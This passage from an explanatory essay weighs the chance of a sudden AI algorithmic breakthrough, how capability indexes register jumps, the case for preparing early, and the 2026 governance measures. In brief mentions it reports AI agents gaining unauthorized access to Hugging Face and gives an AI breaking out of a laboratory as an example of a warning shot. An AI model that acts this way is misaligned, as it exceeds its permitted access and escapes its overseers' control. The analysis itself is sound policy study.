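This conflicts with the view of Genewein and colleagues, who credit efficiency gains largely to many small changes. The evidence they cite begins with image recognition, where the balance between large and small changes may be different. Gundlach and colleagues have more direct evidence for language models because they tested the components separately. Their result supports Russell's view that a few ideas can matter enormously.

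At 2017's scale, the transformer's 77-fold gain equaled 2.7 years of compute growth at a rate of fivefold a year (ln 77 / ln 5). The rest of its advantage appeared gradually as developers built larger models, so the evidence doesn't show that such ideas cause jumps. A small team with less compute would have seen even less of the advantage and might have dropped the idea as a modest improvement. This counts against the idea that someone with one graphics card will find the next great method. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes replies that such patterns reflect language models' dependence on data and compute, and wouldn't apply to a brain-like algorithm.

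The same result also suggests that when a method's advantage grows with scale, discovering it later causes a larger jump. Suppose nobody had invented the transformer until 2023, and developers had spent the extra six years building larger LSTMs. Their data centres would have been big enough for the transformer to show a 352-fold advantage almost at once, equivalent to 3.6 years of compute growth.

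Reasoning models made a smaller difference by this measure. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that they were worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, or 1.4 years of growth, though they also cost much more to run. None of these three advances came close to the ten-year threshold.

### Why one test can leap while the index doesn't

The gains from reasoning models looked much more sudden on individual tests than on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose from very low to above 75% within months. The index, by Wiblin's account, started rising two to three times faster in September 2024 and has kept roughly that pace since, without a large jump.

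The index places models and benchmarks on the same scale. In a simplified form, a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−a(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise when capability passes that difficulty. Here *e* is the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718. Suppose *a* is 0.5, and a new model scores 154 on the index when the previous one scored 146:

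| Benchmark difficulty | Old model (146) | New model (154) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 150 | 12% | 88% |
| 180 | 0% | 0% |

The eight-point gain may be less than a year of normal progress, even though the leap looks very large on the middle test alone. If training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 13.5-fold. With the coefficient of 6.5 that Cunningham and colleagues use, the index should then rise by 6.5 × ln 13.5, or about 17 points a year. On these figures, the new model is about six months ahead of the old one.

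Scores on a benchmark can also jump because it depends on one skill. If a new method lets models keep track of what they have tried, their scores on a test of unfamiliar games may rise sharply, while their scores on most other tests hardly change. An index that averages about 40 benchmarks will then move only a little.

For the same reason, a steady index is weak evidence that no important discovery has happened. Most benchmarks test a model on separate tasks and have it start fresh on each one, so they don't measure what it would learn in six months at a job. Somebody could solve continual learning and see almost no effect on the index at first. A large jump in the index would be much better evidence of a general breakthrough, because one specialized skill couldn't easily cause it. But the cause might also be that a developer trained a much larger model.

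### New paradigms beyond human level

A discovery could also cause a jump after AI reaches human level. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: more scale, new paradigms, large groups of cooperating agents, and AI that improves AI. Developers could follow all four at once, and progress on one could help the others.

In their account, a new paradigm might use chips that work more like neurons, rely on reinforcement learning from the start, or represent the world explicitly. It might need far less data or energy, or overcome basic limits on what present networks can compute. They consider the effects of such a shift nearly impossible to predict. They suggest studying the theory of superintelligence in ways that don't depend on any particular design, so that some results would still apply after a shift.

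They also doubt that human-level AI would bring one great transformation. They think a series of large changes may be more likely, as AI leads to advances in one field after another. Cost is one reason the first system might have a limited effect. If a task took $1 billion of computing, and the cost of a fixed task fell fourfold a year, as they estimate, it would still cost about $250,000 six years later. A discovery that produced human-level AI at the initial price would be a major scientific achievement, but the system would be too expensive to replace many workers such as accountants.

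Genewein and colleagues expect new paradigms to come mainly when the present one stops improving. That timing could make a jump larger. If spending on chips levelled off in the 2030s, compute would grow only as fast as chips improved, which they put at about 1.5-fold a year. An algorithm 100 times more efficient would then equal about 11 years of growth in compute (ln 100 / ln 1.5), instead of 2.9. That would pass AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, and the data centres to run the algorithm would already exist.

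## What does the chance of a sudden breakthrough justify doing now?

Someone who thinks a jump is unlikely may still want to prepare for one, because preparation takes years and a jump might leave only weeks. Starting now is worthwhile if

p × L > C.

- **p** is the chance that a damaging breakthrough arrives before people who waited would be ready.
- **L** is the loss that starting now would avoid in that case.
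- **C** is the cost of starting now.

Suppose a programme of safety research, testing and emergency planning takes ten years and costs $20 billion. Once complete, it would prevent $1 trillion of damage from a sudden advance. If the advance came within the ten years, the programme would be about half finished on average. Suppose it would then prevent half as much damage, or $500 billion, while people who waited for a clear sign before starting would prevent none.

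| Chance of a damaging jump within ten years | Expected damage prevented | Gain after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5 billion | −$15 billion |
| 4% | $20 billion | 0 |
| 10% | $50 billion | $30 billion |
| 25% | $125 billion | $105 billion |

These figures leave out jumps after the tenth year, when the finished programme would prevent all the damage, so they understate the case for starting now.

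But most breakthroughs wouldn't cause a damaging jump. Lindy's law gives a 53% chance of an idea as big as the transformer within ten years. If human-level AI needs four such ideas and the searches are independent, the chance of finding all four in that time is about 8%. If one in ten of these breakthroughs led to a damaging jump, the chance of such a jump would be about 5% in the first case and 0.8% in the second. The $20 billion programme would just pay for itself at 5% and lose money at 0.8%. A $2 billion programme that worked equally well would be worthwhile in both cases.

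The result also depends on L, the size of the loss. If a jump could kill everybody, L is so large that almost any expense looks justified. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can defend every extra dollar of safety spending this way. They add that the harms of too much caution, such as research that never gets done, are harder to see than a disaster. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing measures than for setting a budget, and cheap measures that would help in many futures rank highest.

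### The asteroid and the Mars colony

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell imagines that astronomers find a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. He argues that nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution, because we can't predict how long it will take.

Unlike an asteroid on a known collision course, a breakthrough has no known date. It might never come, or might do no harm, which lowers *p*. But the lack of a date also makes waiting riskier. If engineers knew they needed ten years to deflect the asteroid, they could start in 2050 and still have time to spare, but nobody can plan that way for a discovery.

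Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about superhuman AI to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Russell replies that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies are spending enormous sums to make AI more capable. He thinks a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people will breathe there.

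Russell is right about the effort going into AI. But Ng's comparison also assumes that the problem will develop slowly. A Mars colony would fill up over decades, so people could see overcrowding coming and act in time. If we get as much warning with AI, Ng's advice to wait is much more reasonable.

### Will there be a warning?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks there won't be a warning sign of human-level AI that people agree on. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire as smoke entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded to the smoke, but five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Each student tried to look calm while checking the others, who also looked calm.

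Yudkowsky says smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is. People leave when they hear the alarm because they know everyone else has heard it too, so nobody will look foolish for reacting.

He argues that human-level AI will have no such alarm because even the people closest to an invention often misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. People outside the leading team know less, so they are even less able to tell. And when a machine passes what was thought to be a landmark, such as beating the world chess champion, people can always conclude that the task was easier than they had thought.

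Most of a panel of famous researchers had just agreed that human-level AI was far off when Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two gave tentative answers, one of which was that a robot couldn't put away the dishes without breaking them. He concluded that their confidence about the distant future didn't come from any real model of progress.

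A reader of the essay adds that even a perfect forecaster might give no warning. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should expect to need 20 more rolls, and that forecast is still right just before the final roll.

Some events of 2026 look like an alarm. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement signed by more than 1,200 people, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes growing agreement among AI leaders that a slowdown may become necessary, but that no company can risk slowing down alone.

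This counts against part of Yudkowsky's argument, since people in the industry could now voice alarm without looking foolish. But he had allowed for this, writing that the signs might eventually become blatant enough to make such talk acceptable, and that people would still disagree, which they did. Two months after the statement, President Trump and six technology companies signed a safety accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

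*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* distinguishes a fire alarm from a warning shot, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. A gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad would be a fire alarm if people widely agreed that general reasoning would soon follow. A language model reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, but people did not widely agree on this. The clearest warning shot came in July 2026, when many AI agents gained unauthorized access to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

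So there were warnings in 2026, but still no sign accepted by nearly everyone. The warnings also came from systems that companies had already built, so nobody could have learned from them that a researcher elsewhere was about to find a better learning algorithm.

### Objections to preparing early

It is possible to prepare for a design that doesn't exist yet. Sarma and colleagues recommend technical expertise in government, the capacity to test AI systems, ways to track progress, and forums where countries can coordinate, all of which would still be useful if a completely different method replaced today's. Yudkowsky's case for preparing early is weaker. He says that useful research was already under way in 2017, and that anyone who disagrees should spend two hours trying to think of something to do. That is a good reason to look, but they may not find anything.

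The objection is stronger against technical work. Researchers might learn nothing about a brain-like algorithm from a tool for reading a transformer's internal values. Sarma and colleagues also admit that many of their own proposals won't be ready if human-level AI arrives within a few years.

False alarms plausibly reduce credibility, but there is little direct evidence about how much credibility AI warnings have lost. Yudkowsky can't remember ever leaving a building for a fire alarm when there was a real fire, yet people keep leaving. They only have to stand outside for ten minutes. One of his readers, however, replied that he normally ignores fire alarms.

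A recent warning shows how officials might limit the damage. On 2 December, the National Security Agency said AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some encryption now in use (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). The agency and eight technology companies urged organizations to upgrade immediately (Sabin and Olson, *Tech giants issue urgent AI encryption warning*, 2026). But the White House said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

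This gave people something specific to do and a limit on how much to worry. If no attack follows, the upgrades will still have made their systems safer. A warning that led the government to stop all AI training for a year would be much harder to repeat after a false alarm.

*Caution delays benefits.* In Russell's article, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, complains that gloomy predictions often ignore benefits such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Russell answers that there will be no benefits if nobody controls the risks. He cites nuclear power, which added about a tenth as much capacity per year from 1991 to 2010 as it had just before the Chernobyl disaster.

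That example supports both men. The world lost a lot of nuclear power because of the accident, but also because the public feared another one. The objection applies mainly to measures that slow development, since testing capacity and emergency plans delay it very little.

*Gradual progress would let people learn from mistakes.* Etzioni expects "canaries", early signs that human-level AI is approaching, to give people time to respond. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, says this depends on whether the signs would appear long enough before human-level AI does. Most technologies improve gradually, so this objection to preparing early is strong for the most likely future, but it fails if a sudden breakthrough occurs, which is the less likely case that early preparation is meant for.

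The response to the Hugging Face incident gives some idea of how long it takes to learn from an incident. The companies reached their accord about eleven weeks later and set themselves a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum internal controls, more than six months after the incident. That is quick enough if progress takes years, but it would be much too slow if a new algorithm could reach human level in one training run.

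### Compute thresholds and a cheap discovery

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 17 times the compute used to train Chinchilla. California's law, SB 53, covers "frontier" models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold. Many of the duties in both state laws apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

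Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. But it works only as long as dangerous abilities require a lot of compute. If a model that now takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train needed only a hundredth as much, it would fall below all three thresholds.

In Byrnes's more extreme scenario, training takes place on a single gaming graphics card. A card doing 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach the European threshold and 32,000 to reach the American ones.

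A large laboratory would probably use a 100-fold gain to build a much more capable model with the same compute, so that model would still be above the thresholds. The transformer's advantage also grew with scale, so a new method may need a large training run before it becomes dangerous. Small companies are the most likely to fall outside the rules, and they are doing much of the work on alternatives to language models. Their revenue would also keep them below the $500 million limit.

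The European law partly remedies this by letting the European Commission designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if it took little compute. The Commission's scientific panel can alert it to such a model, but somebody still has to find out that the model exists.

### Measures that don't depend on compute

The chance of a sudden breakthrough is a reason to test new systems before laboratories use them internally. A laboratory might use a system for its own research months before selling it. AI could speed up AI research during that time, so testing only before public release could come too late. Newsday reports that under an executive order Trump signed in June 2026, the federal government can vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release if the developer agrees. A group of policy advocates objected that the process was confidential and, in the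 *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), asked Trump to publish the framework.

Testing before internal use would close this gap, though evaluators would have to keep retesting any system that went on learning.

*Duties to report research advances.* A law could require a developer to tell a government office within a week if it reaches a fixed score with a tenth of the compute of its previous best method. This would catch a discovery that sharply reduces the compute needed, provided the developer knew about the rule. The main danger is a leak, because rivals benefit from knowing that a method works even without the details, as Szilard feared with fission. The encryption case shows that companies will sometimes voluntarily disclose a sensitive discovery to the government, but they have less reason to disclose one that gives them a commercial lead. Sarma and colleagues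 see the same difficulty with measurements of how much AI research is done by AI, and suggest that companies agree on a shared format.

Outside evaluators who work inside a laboratory, with access to its experiments, could notice an advance before the company files any report. But the laboratory controls that access, and evaluators who find something alarming need the right to tell someone outside.

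*Emergency powers.* A government could give an agency the power to stop a training run for 30 days, or to order a company to secure a model's weights. It would need to pass the law before a breakthrough, because a legislature would struggle to write a good one within weeks. Of the four measures, only this one could stop an unwilling developer. It is also the easiest to abuse, and it is useless if nobody tells the agency about the breakthrough.

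Sarma and colleagues advise against making such powers start automatically when AI passes some test, because people dispute what a result means at the time and earlier milestones changed policy very little. They prefer to have milestones trigger a reassessment, for example when AI completes software projects that take people several weeks. If the trigger turned out to be wrong, an automatic review would cost little, whereas an automatic shutdown could cost billions.

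### What was in place by December 2026

"Pacing the Frontier" asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. It doesn't ask for an immediate slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who endorses the request, quotes it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. By the argument at the start of this section, the request is sensible because developing the tools requires giving up far less than using them.

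In September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators embedded in the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. These promises cover only the two companies.

The White House accord followed on 29 September. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. As Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) explains, each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

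1. Internal controls monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for attempts to hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor checks them independently.
4. An independent committee of the board reads the audits and makes sure the company acts on them.

The controls apply during training as well as after release, so they could catch a sudden advance early. But the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no formal means of enforcement. It also lacks a common test method and a common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Reuters reports that the companies agreed in December to appoint the internal team and auditor by the end of the year, and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027. A government task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120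 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Suppose someone discovers a far better learning algorithm in February 2027, after those deadlines, and starts using it privately. The table shows what each measure could do in the first few weeks.

| Measure | If a leading laboratory makes the discovery | If an unknown start-up makes it |
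|---|---|---|
| Pacing letter | Signers could call for a coordinated slowdown, but the tools may not exist yet | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators | Could notice within days at Anthropic or OpenAI, if they are in place and can see research | Nothing |
| White House accord | The internal team or auditor could alert the board, which could order changes | Nothing, because the start-up hasn't signed |
| June executive order | Nothing until the company prepares a public release | The same, and only if the start-up volunteers |
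| EU AI Act | The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP | The Commission could designate the model, if it found out |
| California and New York laws | Reports of serious incidents within 15 days and 72 hours respectively; California also receives summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Probably nothing, if training stays below 10²⁶ operations |

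If a leading laboratory made the advance, several people would probably know within weeks, but the company would still mostly decide for itself whether to continue. If a start-up made it, perhaps nobody outside the company would know. Requiring companies of any size to report large efficiency gains would be the most cost-effective way to keep outsiders informed, but it would still depend on the discoverers recognizing what they had found and being willing to report it.
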